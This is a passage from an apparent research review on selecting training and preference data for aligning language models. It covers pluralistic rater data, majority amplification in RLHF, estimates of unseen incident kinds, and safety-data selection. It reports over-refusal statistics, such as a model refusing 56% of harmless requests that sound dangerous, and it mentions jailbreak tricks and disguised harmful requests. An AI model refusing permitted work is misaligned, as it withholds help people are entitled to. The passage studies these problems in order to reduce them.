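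A related result concerns traits that are absent at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to reinforcement learning on small language models. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and relative success. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, this covariance is

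p(1 − p) × (difference in relative success)

where p is the share of responses with the trait. If p is 0, the change is 0, however well the trait would have been rewarded. The experiments confirmed that a trait which no response displays can neither spread nor decline. At a share of 2%, the same advantage produces a change about 13 times smaller than at 50%.

If a model never explains a minority position, later reinforcement learning cannot reward it for doing so, even if the graders would have welcomed the explanation. This is a reason to keep rare kinds of response in the earlier training set. It is unclear how often the problem occurs, because a model may already have learned the position from its pretraining text.

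### An experiment on minority viewpoints

The text experiments above test general helpfulness, exam knowledge, reasoning and code, so they don't show whether selecting alignment data by a diversity rule makes a model worse at presenting minority views. FairDeDup is the closest in design to a test of this, but it concerns images and the perceived characteristics of people in them.

To test this, researchers would need a pool of texts on perhaps 50 disputed questions, in which people have labelled the position each text takes. They would apply each selection method to the same pool and count how many texts the method keeps for each position. They would then train the same model on each selection, repeating each run several times, and include random choice and explicit quotas for positions as comparisons.

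The researchers could take one selection and vary only the share of minority-view texts, replacing them with majority-view texts of similar length and quality. This would isolate the effect of the mix of opinions, since selections made by different methods also differ in many other ways. In the example pool, minority-view texts can make up 0% of the texts a threshold filter keeps, about 6% of a random selection and 22% of a determinantal selection. Training on sets with these three shares would show whether the difference matters and whether a few examples are enough.

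In the test, researchers would ask each model to state the minority position, give the best reasons for it, and answer an open question on the subject. People who hold the position could judge whether the model had stated it fairly. If they accepted 80% of one model's answers and 70% of another's, the researchers would need about 290 independent ratings for each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. MT-bench has only 80 questions across all subjects, so it could easily miss such a loss.

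A model pretrained on both sides of a debate may still state the minority view well after alignment training that includes none of these texts. A developer could then worry less about this kind of loss. But the model might state the view when asked and stop mentioning it in answers to open questions, so the researchers should score the two abilities separately.

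## Studies of human raters: diverse texts and diverse people

A preference dataset records responses and which ones people preferred, but measures of text diversity usually ignore the preferences. If a developer swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, the Vendi Score, the mean pairwise distance and the number of clusters would stay the same because the texts hadn't changed, but a model trained on the data would learn the opposite preferences. Replacing one group of raters with another could also change what the model learns without affecting these measures.

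Preference datasets often have few raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset, an early and widely used collection of preferences, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, or almost 1,500 each on average. The dataset reflects only those people's judgements, however many topics its prompts cover.

### What raters have to choose from

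Recruiting more people doesn't help much if they have to choose between nearly identical responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a response that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the raters can only show which secular response they like best.

To find out how common this is, the researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most tested one of two contrasts that explain much of the variation in a worldwide survey of values. The first is between traditional or religious values and secular ones. The second is between "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. The researchers prepared three responses to each prompt, one for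 each side and one balanced, and added an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3.

Each of 15,000 people, drawn from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, saw 20 of these sets. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced responses, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the range of their scores covered only 41% of the participants' scores. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

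Developers usually create candidates by sampling a model several times, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Each response is independent, so all four in a set can take the same side. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one. If the chance of a traditional response were the same for every prompt, 15% would correspond to about 4% per response, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is 0.15. A developer would then need 23 responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far more than a rater can sensibly compare. Increasing the randomness doesn't reliably help, because it can change the words without changing the values they express.

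Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a change to the prompt:

1. The developer gives one model the user's message and asks for four responses together that "represent diverse values". The instruction doesn't list the values.
2. The model writes the responses one after another, so it can make each new one differ from those it has already written.
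3. The developer separates the four responses and shows them to a rater as the candidates.
4. The rater chooses one, and the developer trains on that choice as usual.

This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. Many sets still lack one side. The positions included also depend on the model's interpretation of "diverse values", so any that fall outside it will still be missing.

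The researchers also tested whether models could learn from the new candidates. Using prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 raters and responses from 21 different models, they fine-tuned Llama models towards each of the four values in turn. Models trained on independently sampled candidates, including PRISM's original ones, beat the untrained model on the target value only about as often as chance. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from a single model beat it roughly 70–90% of the time. Although PRISM drew on many raters and models, its responses were not varied enough for the Llama models to learn these values.

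GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses in this test and judged the results, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the trained models would suit real people. It is still good evidence about the candidates, because the judge was the same in every condition.

The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. With one rater per prompt, a developer can't tell whether an unusual choice reflects the rater or the prompt.

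### Who judges something harmful

Judgements of safety also differ between groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, together with the prompts that produced them. The researchers recruited about the same number of people from each of 30 groups, defined by combining two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. People from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each image.

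When a woman and a man rated how harmful they found an image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. These modest differences shrank when people judged how harmful others would find the image.

Combinations of characteristics sometimes mattered more than single ones. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole but 1.39 for its Black members. A dataset balanced separately by age and ethnicity could include very few Black members of Generation Z.

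Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. The researchers simulated an ordinary safety review by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, as separate groups, would each flag 24–28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category that the other raters would pass as safe. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many biased images that the wider group found harmful. The trained raters' backgrounds are unknown, and their training may explain some of the gap. The researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so disagreement would probably be rarer in an ordinary collection.

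In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of text and used them to train models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases.

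Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. The researchers then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, as did models trained on liberals' ratings compared with those trained on conservatives'.

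Those scores came from GPT-4o-mini, so a higher score means that a model came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might score lower and still suit Black users better.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways to handle disagreement. Every method reduced toxicity relative to the untrained models, but by different amounts.

| What the training data kept | Change in toxicity score |
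|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than using the majority vote. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters is information rather than noise. The amount of data may explain part of the result, since requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses. But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average is a single number that doesn't show whether anyone dissented. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using majority votes, but weaker evidence that training models on the disagreement itself helps.

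### How training enlarges a majority

Even if a dataset records every rater's choice, the trained model may not give each answer as often as raters chose it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this for two possible answers in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Their result covers standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

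Suppose a share p of raters prefer A. The reward model learns rewards r that reproduce this share:

e^r(A) / e^r(B) = p/(1 − p)

Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty's strength is β. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the odds of A after training are

odds of A = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

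If 80% of raters prefer A, p/(1 − p) is 4. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, and 4¹⁰ is about a million. A model that started with no preference between the answers would therefore give B about once in a million responses, even though the 20% of raters who prefer B are fully represented in the data.

Even if B's supporters increase to 45% of the raters, the model still gives A 88% of the time. If the raters are evenly split, their feedback cancels out and the model keeps its starting preference, which is not neutral if models already lean the way Community Alignment suggests.

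The result describes the mathematical optimum, which real training may stop short of. It also leaves out a third answer that explains both positions, which most raters might prefer to A or B.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the usual penalty in two, so that one part keeps the answers varied and the other keeps them likely under the starting model. A new setting, α, controls the variety, and the exponent on the raters' odds becomes 1/α. With α at 1 and a neutral starting model, an 80/20 split among raters gives an 80/20 split in the answers. In tests with a small Mistral model, the method made answers more varied with less loss of quality than sampling more randomly did.

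They don't recommend exact proportionality in practice, because quality fell when α was high. One likely reason is that some disagreement is error. Raters of the HH dataset disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. If one rater in five overlooks an arithmetic mistake, the model shouldn't repeat it in a fifth of its answers. The exponent that suppresses minority views also suppresses mistakes, and the formula can't distinguish them.

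### Equal shares, matching shares and departure from a norm

Exact proportionality is only one possible aim. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) distinguish three meanings of "diverse" as applied to groups of people. A group has egalitarian diversity if every category has an equal share. It has representative diversity if the shares match those in a reference population. It has normic diversity if its members differ from what counts as the norm in that population.

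The norm is often the largest category, but it can also depend on status. In a patriarchal society where women are slightly more than half the population, men are still the norm, so an all-female group would be highly diverse in the normic sense but have no diversity in the egalitarian sense.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, compare egalitarian, representative and normic diversity using a population with four ethnic groups that make up 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. One panel of raters might have shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, and another 0%, 20%, 20% and 60%. An egalitarian measure gives both panels the same score because it doesn't depend on which group has which share. The first panel is more representative because its shares are closer to the population's. (The paper suggests the opposite, which looks like a slip.) If the first group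 has long dominated positions of power and the fourth has been shut out of them, the second panel is more diverse in the normic sense.

The concepts lead to different selection rules. Suppose a developer can select 60 items on assisted dying from the example pool, which contains 300 that express the majority view and 60 that express the minority view. Suppose also that a survey finds that 30% of the public hold the minority view.

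| Aim | Selection rule | Majority and minority places | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | An equal quota for each view | 30 and 30 | Small groups, however small |
| Representative of the pool | Random choice or proportional places | 50 and 10 | People who write or rate the most |
| Representative of the public | Quotas taken from the survey | 42 and 18 | Large groups, even if they seldom write |
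| Normic | Extra places for people outside the norm, such as disabled people | Depends on their views | Groups that someone has identified as excluded |

Equal quotas for clusters are egalitarian if the clusters match the views. Random selection and proportional quotas are both representative of the pool, so neither corrects for a side that is underrepresented in it.

Steel and colleagues distinguish normic diversity from complementarity, an idea from conservation biology that favours whatever is rare elsewhere. Farthest seems closer to complementarity, because it favoured garbled text for the same reason it favoured the minority view. It selects by distance, which can measure rarity but not whether a group has been unjustly excluded.

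The best aim depends on the task. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss labelling hate speech in Spanish, where offensive terms vary by region. Representative selection makes sense if people are best at judging texts in their own dialect. But most people may miss some demeaning terms that the people they target may recognise more readily, which is a reason for normic selection.

Researchers in British Columbia combined the aims when they recruited a panel of citizens to discuss a store of human tissue for medical research. They roughly matched the panel to the census but guaranteed at least two places each to First Nations people and people with genetic or chronic disabilities. Policy on the store could affect those groups more than others, and strict proportions might have left them out.

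### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Quotas are the simplest way to put any of these aims into practice. The developer lists the groups, decides how many people to recruit from each, and can explain the decision to anyone. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. DIVE recruited at least 23 people for each of its 30 groups and paid each person $22.50. Adding three categories of political orientation would make 90 groups, which would require at least 2,070 people and about $47,000 for the same 1,000 images.

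Active learning chooses the next example to label according to what the model has learned so far. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, extend it to choosing the person as well. At each round, the algorithm selects a batch of texts, picks one available annotator for each text, adds their labels to the data and retrains the model. The researchers tested three ways to pick the annotator:

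- the person who has most often used the label that is rarest in the data so far
- the person whose earlier texts are least similar to the new one, as measured by embeddings
- the person whose record of texts and labels is least like those of the other available annotators

None of these requires demographic information. On a set of chatbot conversations with about 73 safety judgements each, the last method improved predictions most for the people whom the model predicted worst. For the worst-predicted tenth of annotators, the average gap between predicted and actual judgements was 0.370, compared with 0.453 when annotators were picked at random (0 would be a perfect match). But while predictions improved for some dissenters, the gap between the predictions and the overall distribution of judgements grew from 0.100 to 0.142.

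On tweets with only about four annotators each, the choice of method made little difference. The approach needs a large and varied pool of people, so it can't replace broad recruitment. It might also favour careless annotators, because their labels are also unusual.

In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proposed a method for developers who use AI to predict most people's preferences and can afford to ask about only some of them. It scores how well the data represents each person by taking 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions, with no error for the questions the person has answered. The value of asking person i another question is approximately proportional to

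expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here Uᵢ is the person's current score and wᵢ is the priority the developer gives them. The setting ρ determines how much extra weight people with low scores get. The algorithm selects the question with the highest value, updates that person's score and repeats until the budget runs out.

In one of the main tests, ρ is −5 and members of a target group have double priority. The same reduction in error counts almost twice as much for a person with a score of 0.75 as for a person with a score of 0.90, because (1.40/1.25)⁶ is 1.97. If only the second person belongs to the target group, the two count about equally. The formula makes explicit the trade-offs that a developer has to make anyway.

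Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people and on existing survey answers, revealing the known answers as if someone had just given them. With answers to 20% of the questions, the method represented both the average person and the worst-represented tenth better than random questioning or the other methods tested. Doubling the target group's priority without protecting low scorers (ρ = 1) gave a tenth of the people more than a third of the questions. Setting ρ to −5 instead reduced the harm to everyone else.

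The gains were smaller after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, doing so changed the trained models' scores for people in the training data by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the method beat random questioning by at least 0.37 points. Finding informative questions therefore seems to have mattered more than deciding whom to favour.

The method also relies on other AI models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. Suppose all the models assign a 90% probability to someone preferring a secular reply, but the person wants a religious one. The estimated error is 0.09 and the actual error is 0.81, so the algorithm may never ask that person. This is a serious weakness if the models share biases. Quotas would at least ensure that someone from the person's group gets a question.

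### Objections to selecting by group

Raters' demographics are a poor proxy for their opinions. In the study by Ali and colleagues, raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Van der Meer and colleagues also cite evidence that demographic differences alone don't capture the diversity of opinions. A panel could meet its quotas for age, gender and ethnicity and still include nobody who opposes the majority view on assisted dying.

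Defenders of demographic quotas can reply that the labels still predict something, as DIVE shows, and are available before anyone has rated anything. The labels are probably most useful for recruitment. Once people have answered some questions, a developer can select by their answers instead, or ask for their views directly. Labels are much less useful for replacing people with simulations. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small AI model which demographic group to imitate, its ratings correlated with those of real members of that group at only about 0.23.

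Another objection is that some minority views are false or harmful, and equal quotas would give them undeserved space. Steel and colleagues mention journalists who gave climate sceptics as much attention as mainstream climate scientists. Representative diversity avoids this if the reference population is climate scientists, whose views reflect the evidence, but not necessarily if it is the general public. Normic diversity doesn't require space for every rare opinion either. Its purpose is to include unfairly excluded people, so holding a minority view, as white supremacists do in many places, is not a reason for extra representation.

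This reply works for questions with a well-supported answer, but someone has to decide which questions those are, and many disputes mix facts with values. Evidence can show how often patients change their minds after requesting an assisted death, but it can't settle whether the law should allow such requests. A developer who left that legal question to a panel of doctors would be choosing whose values count.

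Finally, small groups give noisy estimates. A representative sample of 500 people contains about 30 from a group that makes up 6% of the population. If 60% of those 30 prefer one response to another, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so most of the group could actually prefer the other response. With 250 people from the group, the margin falls to about 6 points. A developer can recruit extra members to measure the group's view accurately, then give each member's ratings less weight if the aim is to represent the population.

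Combining many questions also helps, but only for finding general patterns. DIVE has roughly 1,000 ratings from each of its 30 groups, enough to study how a group tends to judge biased or violent images, but it has only about one rating per group for any particular image.

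## Rare safety-relevant cases

A wrong reply could contribute to a death if the user is at risk, but does almost no harm if the prompt is garbled text. Measures based on abundance don't account for this difference at any order q, so a developer has to add information about harm separately.

### Ranking species for the ark

Conservationists with limited money also have to decide what to save, and rarity alone is a poor guide. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a formula for ranking conservation projects:

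R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinct the species is from others, and U is its value apart from its contribution to diversity. ΔP is how much the project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is what the project costs. Suppose a lizard has a D of 10 and a U of 0, and $1 million would raise its chance of survival by 0.05. Its R is 0.5. A goat with a D of 2 and a U of 3, whose chance would rise by 0.2 for the same money, has an R of 1.0, so it gets priority. According to Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), Weitzman wanted a rule that ranks each species without reference to the size of the budget, and this one closely approximates the best choice.

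ΔP is useful for training data too. An example adds little if the model already handles that kind of message well, however harmful a mistake would be. Adding D and U works less well. Conservationists seldom have to deal with worthless species, but a garbled text has no value and would still rank well because of its high D.

Someone also has to set U. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) reports Weitzman and Andrew Metrick's finding that large, furry or feathered animals attract most of the attention and funding, while species like the sand skink, a small Florida lizard, get less. *The ecological importance of species and the Noah's Ark problem* objects that the standard economic approach favours species that people value directly, and proposes ranking species by their role in the ecosystem instead. A developer could make a similar mistake by giving the most weight to the most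 publicised harms.

Another option is to put weights into a diversity index. A weighted version of the Gini–Simpson index is

G = Σ wᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where wᵢ can stand for ecological importance or economic value. If the at-risk messages get a weight of 100, garbled text gets 0 and everything else gets 1, the at-risk messages supply 85% of the example pool's score. But the index depends on how the developer divides the types. Splitting the cooking items into equal halves for baking and frying raises their contribution from 0.24 to 0.42.

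### Expected loss

For data selection, it is simpler to start from the harm a developer wants to prevent:

expected loss = Σ fᵢ × eᵢ × hᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often messages of type i occur when people use the model, not their share of the pool. The chance that the trained model responds wrongly is eᵢ, and the harm of a wrong response is hᵢ.

Suppose one message in ten is about cooking and one in 10,000 comes from someone at risk, and that a wrong reply to someone at risk does 100,000 times as much harm as a bad recipe. If a bad recipe does one unit of harm, frequency times harm (f × h) is 0.1 for cooking and 10 for at-risk messages. Lowering the error rate by one percentage point therefore prevents 100 times as much harm for at-risk messages as for cooking. If a wrong reply to someone at risk did only 1,000 times as much harm as a bad recipe, the two improvements would prevent the same amount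 of harm.

The formula can also suggest how many examples of each type to include. If the error rate for each type is inversely proportional to its number of training examples, with the same constant for every type, the expected loss is lowest when the number of examples is proportional to √(f × h). The at-risk messages would then get ten times as many examples as cooking, and garbled text would get almost none. Real learning curves won't match this assumption exactly, and estimates of harm will be rough, especially since groups of people differ in what they judge harmful. The square root reduces the effect of errors in these estimates, since overestimating a type's harm tenfold only about triples its number of examples relative to other types.

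### The chance of missing a case

None of this helps if the case never gets into the data. A random draw of n items misses a type of frequency f with probability

(1 − f)^n

A random sample of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 messages. The developer needs to sample about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of including that type at least once, and about 157,000 for a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples. If there are 20 such types, a sample of 30,000 has only a 36% chance of including them all.

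Small tests can miss rare failures in the same way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may respond safely during a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would occur about 100,000 times in a billion. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts can cover up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test. The method is useful for behaviour that a developer already knows to look for.

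### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

The incidents observed so far give some indication of how common unseen kinds are. If kind i has frequency pᵢ, the expected share of future incidents that belong to kinds missing from a sample of n incidents is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, a formula *Forking* (2026) sets out for text. This sum can be estimated even though the frequencies are unknown.

The method came out of codebreaking. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Let F₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. The chance that the next item is of a new kind is about

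F₁/n

If 40 of 1,000 logged incidents are of kinds seen only once, the next incident has about a 4% chance of being of a new kind. This is because, if the log were shuffled, the last incident would be of a new kind only if no other incident shared its kind, which is true of 40 incidents in 1,000.

*The Decomposition of Similarity-Based Diversity and its Bias Correction* (Marcon, Zhang and Hérault, 2014) uses a forest survey from Barro Colorado Island in Panama as an example. The survey counted 20,852 trees of 229 species, and 24 of those species appeared only once. The next tree counted therefore has about a 0.1% chance of belonging to a new species, so the species list is nearly complete by that standard.

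The statistician Anne Chao published an estimate of the number of unseen kinds in 1984, which ecologists call Chao1. If F₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, there are at least about

F₁²/(2F₂)

unseen kinds. With 40 kinds seen once and 10 seen twice, that is 1,600/20, or 80. Suppose all the rare kinds are equally rare and each appears λ times on average. The number seen once is then about λ times the number unseen, and the number seen twice is about λ/2 times the number seen once. Here λ must be 0.5, which gives 80 unseen kinds. If some are rarer than others, the true number is higher, which is why the estimate is a minimum.

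These methods assume independent draws from an unchanging mixture, and correct sorting into kinds. Safety logs can break all of these assumptions:

- A trick for getting round a model's rules can spread on a forum, so one kind of incident fills the log with copies. The estimate of what remains unseen is then too low.
- Attackers change their methods when a developer blocks the old ones, and new products create new ways to fail.
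- A log contains only incidents that somebody noticed. If monitoring never catches a certain kind, that kind is missing however long the log becomes, and neither formula counts it.
- Sorting errors create false rarities. If 20 of the 40 incidents seen once are really misfiled examples of common kinds, the chance of a new kind falls to 2% and the Chao1 estimate falls from 80 to 20.

Cleaning the data first is even worse. Deduplication removes repeats, so almost every kind appears only once and the formula gives a chance near 100%. Deleting rare tags, as #InsTag does, leaves no kind that appears only once, so the formula gives a chance of zero. A developer should therefore run these calculations on the raw log.

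Predicting far ahead is also risky. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) notes that a 1956 extension to larger samples can give impossible values. For the log above, the extension's first two terms put the chance of a new kind at 2% after the log has doubled and at −6% after it has grown sixfold. Estimates that are possible can still be inaccurate. *Forking* used a related method to predict how often new text would contain unfamiliar continuations, and the predictions followed the right pattern but were too low.

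Marcon and colleagues add that nothing is known about how similar unseen species are to observed ones, and they assume the similarity is average. This assumption is generous for safety cases, because an unseen kind of dangerous request may look almost exactly like a harmless one.

### Outliers and disguised requests

Selecting by distance can keep rubbish because rubbish is unlike everything else. K-center greedy, for example, picked a garbled text among its first three items. Selecting by distance can also drop a dangerous request worded like a harmless one, because the request is close to many others and looks redundant.

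Suppose six of the 600 cooking items in the example pool are dangerous requests worded as ordinary kitchen questions, and the embedding doesn't separate them from the other cooking items. The table gives the chance that each method keeps none of the six when it selects up to 100 items.

| Method | Cooking items kept | Chance of keeping none of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60 | 53% |
| K-center greedy | 58 | 54% |
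| Determinantal selection | 23 | 79% |
| Threshold filter at 0.15 | 1 | 99% |
| Total distance (Farthest) | 0 | 100% |

Determinantal selection gave the minority view and the at-risk messages far more space than random choice did, but it is much worse at keeping disguised requests. It makes room for unusual types by cutting the common ones, where these requests are hidden. Raising the distance threshold discards more disguised requests, and lowering it fills the set with rewordings, so no threshold solves both problems. The developer needs different information, such as a person's judgement of what each request is for.

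Errors don't always stand out either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two widely used preference datasets. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because raters had only marked the safer of two. In Anthropic's HH dataset, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. A method that discards outliers would keep most of these unsuitable pairs, because they are typical of the datasets.

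### Experiments on selecting safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a small number of safety examples made models much safer, but more than 2,000 made them refuse more harmless requests (cited in Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*). Researchers have since tested which examples to choose.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, started with 259,000 preference pairs from five public safety datasets and selected 10,000 or 30,000 (11.6%). Their method has three steps:

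1. It runs both responses in a pair through a language model and subtracts the internal numbers for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. The result is a direction in which training would push the model.
2. It finds the 50 main directions in the largest dataset, then adds directions that are specific to the other datasets.
3. It picks pairs one at a time, using a determinant to favour strong pairs that point in directions not yet covered.

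Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on each selection and tested them on six benchmarks. Four of these test resistance to attacks, and the other two cover truthfulness and toxic language. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over the four attack benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama 3B, 30,000 pairs | Gemma 1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma 1B, 30,000 pairs |
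|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.0 | 81.1 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| K-means clusters | 90.7 | 89.8 | 71.3 | 74.9 |
| DOG-DPO without the determinant | 90.8 | 96.1 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| DOG-DPO | 95.6 | 96.6 | 76.5 | 77.3 |

Before this training, 74.6% of attacks on the Llama model and 61.6% of attacks on the Gemma model failed. With all 259,000 pairs, the figures were 97.7% and 74.4%, so the full pool was slightly better for one model and worse for the other. The determinant added four or five points at a budget of 10,000 but at most half a point at 30,000. Diversity seems to matter most when the budget is small, which is consistent with the example pool.

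Two details of the method could harm its handling of rare cases. To avoid noisy outliers, it reduces the weight of pairs that are unusual for their dataset. A pair three standard deviations from the average along one dataset-specific direction keeps only about 1% of its weight there, whether it is noise or describes a real emergency. The method also squares its measurements, so for the directions from the largest dataset, it can't distinguish a pair with swapped labels from the correct one. The main results are averages over whole benchmarks, so they could hide worse performance on one kind of harm.

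Li and colleagues come closer to measuring coverage of harms. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a language model's internal activity into many features, some with recognisable meanings such as "biological weapons". They count a feature as safety-related if it occurs more often in safety data than in general instructions. Their method repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. The 1,200 prompts it selected covered 91.7% of the features that another model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random selection.

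To test whether this made models safer, they used five methods to choose 1,200 prompts each from the same pool, then trained a Llama model on each set. The first column below averages the unsafe replies across six sets of test prompts. The other two show results on two benchmarks of prompts that disguise a harmful request.

| Selection | Unsafe replies, average | Disguised, S-Eval | Disguised, SALAD-Bench |
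|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.1% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Fewest safety features | 13.2% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
| K-means on embeddings | 12.2% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Most new features | 10.9% | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| Most new features per word | 8.9% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

Clustering with a general embedding barely beat random choice. Li and colleagues suggest that topic and vocabulary influence the clusters, whereas their method uses only safety features. This is the best evidence here on disguised requests, and it supports using a similarity measure built for the purpose. It is less clear that coverage itself explains the gain, because choosing examples to cover as few features as possible was barely worse than random choice.

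Li and colleagues' final dataset pairs the 1,200 harmful prompts with 1,200 harmless ones that sound dangerous. When they trained the model on the harmful prompts alone, it refused 56% of such harmless requests on average, compared with 28% when they used the full dataset. The model needs both kinds of prompt to learn which requests to refuse. They acknowledge that such a small dataset may still miss some extreme scenarios.

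Selecting training data for other qualities can unintentionally change a model's safety. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) used several methods to choose 10% of a mixed pool of 300,000 examples for training a model.

| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Hardest examples | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% |
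| Highest quality scores | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% |
| Embedding diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% |

Choosing hard examples raised the task score by 2.9 points but made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Selecting for diversity changed refusals much less. Balancing topics within the high-quality selection reduced the paper's overall measure of behaviour change only from 0.36 to 0.29. Balancing style and refusals as well reduced it to 0.13. The measure is hard to interpret because, by its definition, a value below 1 means a change smaller than the normal variation between training runs, yet the table shows large changes.

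### Quotas by harm category

The simplest way to keep rare harms from being left out is to list them and reserve places for each in the training data. Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that this could help. They trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safety training others had removed, and then sorted the training and test prompts by type of harm.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful replies, standard training | Harmful replies, staged training |
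|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| All categories under 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

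Models gave harmful replies nearly twice as often in categories with little training data. But the rarest category had no harmful replies, perhaps because such requests are easy to recognise, so the number of examples a model needs varies by category. The last column shows the results when Kumar and colleagues kept the same data but trained in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. This reduced harmful replies in the scarce categories by about three quarters, so a developer who can't find more examples of a rare harm may still get better results by reordering the existing ones.

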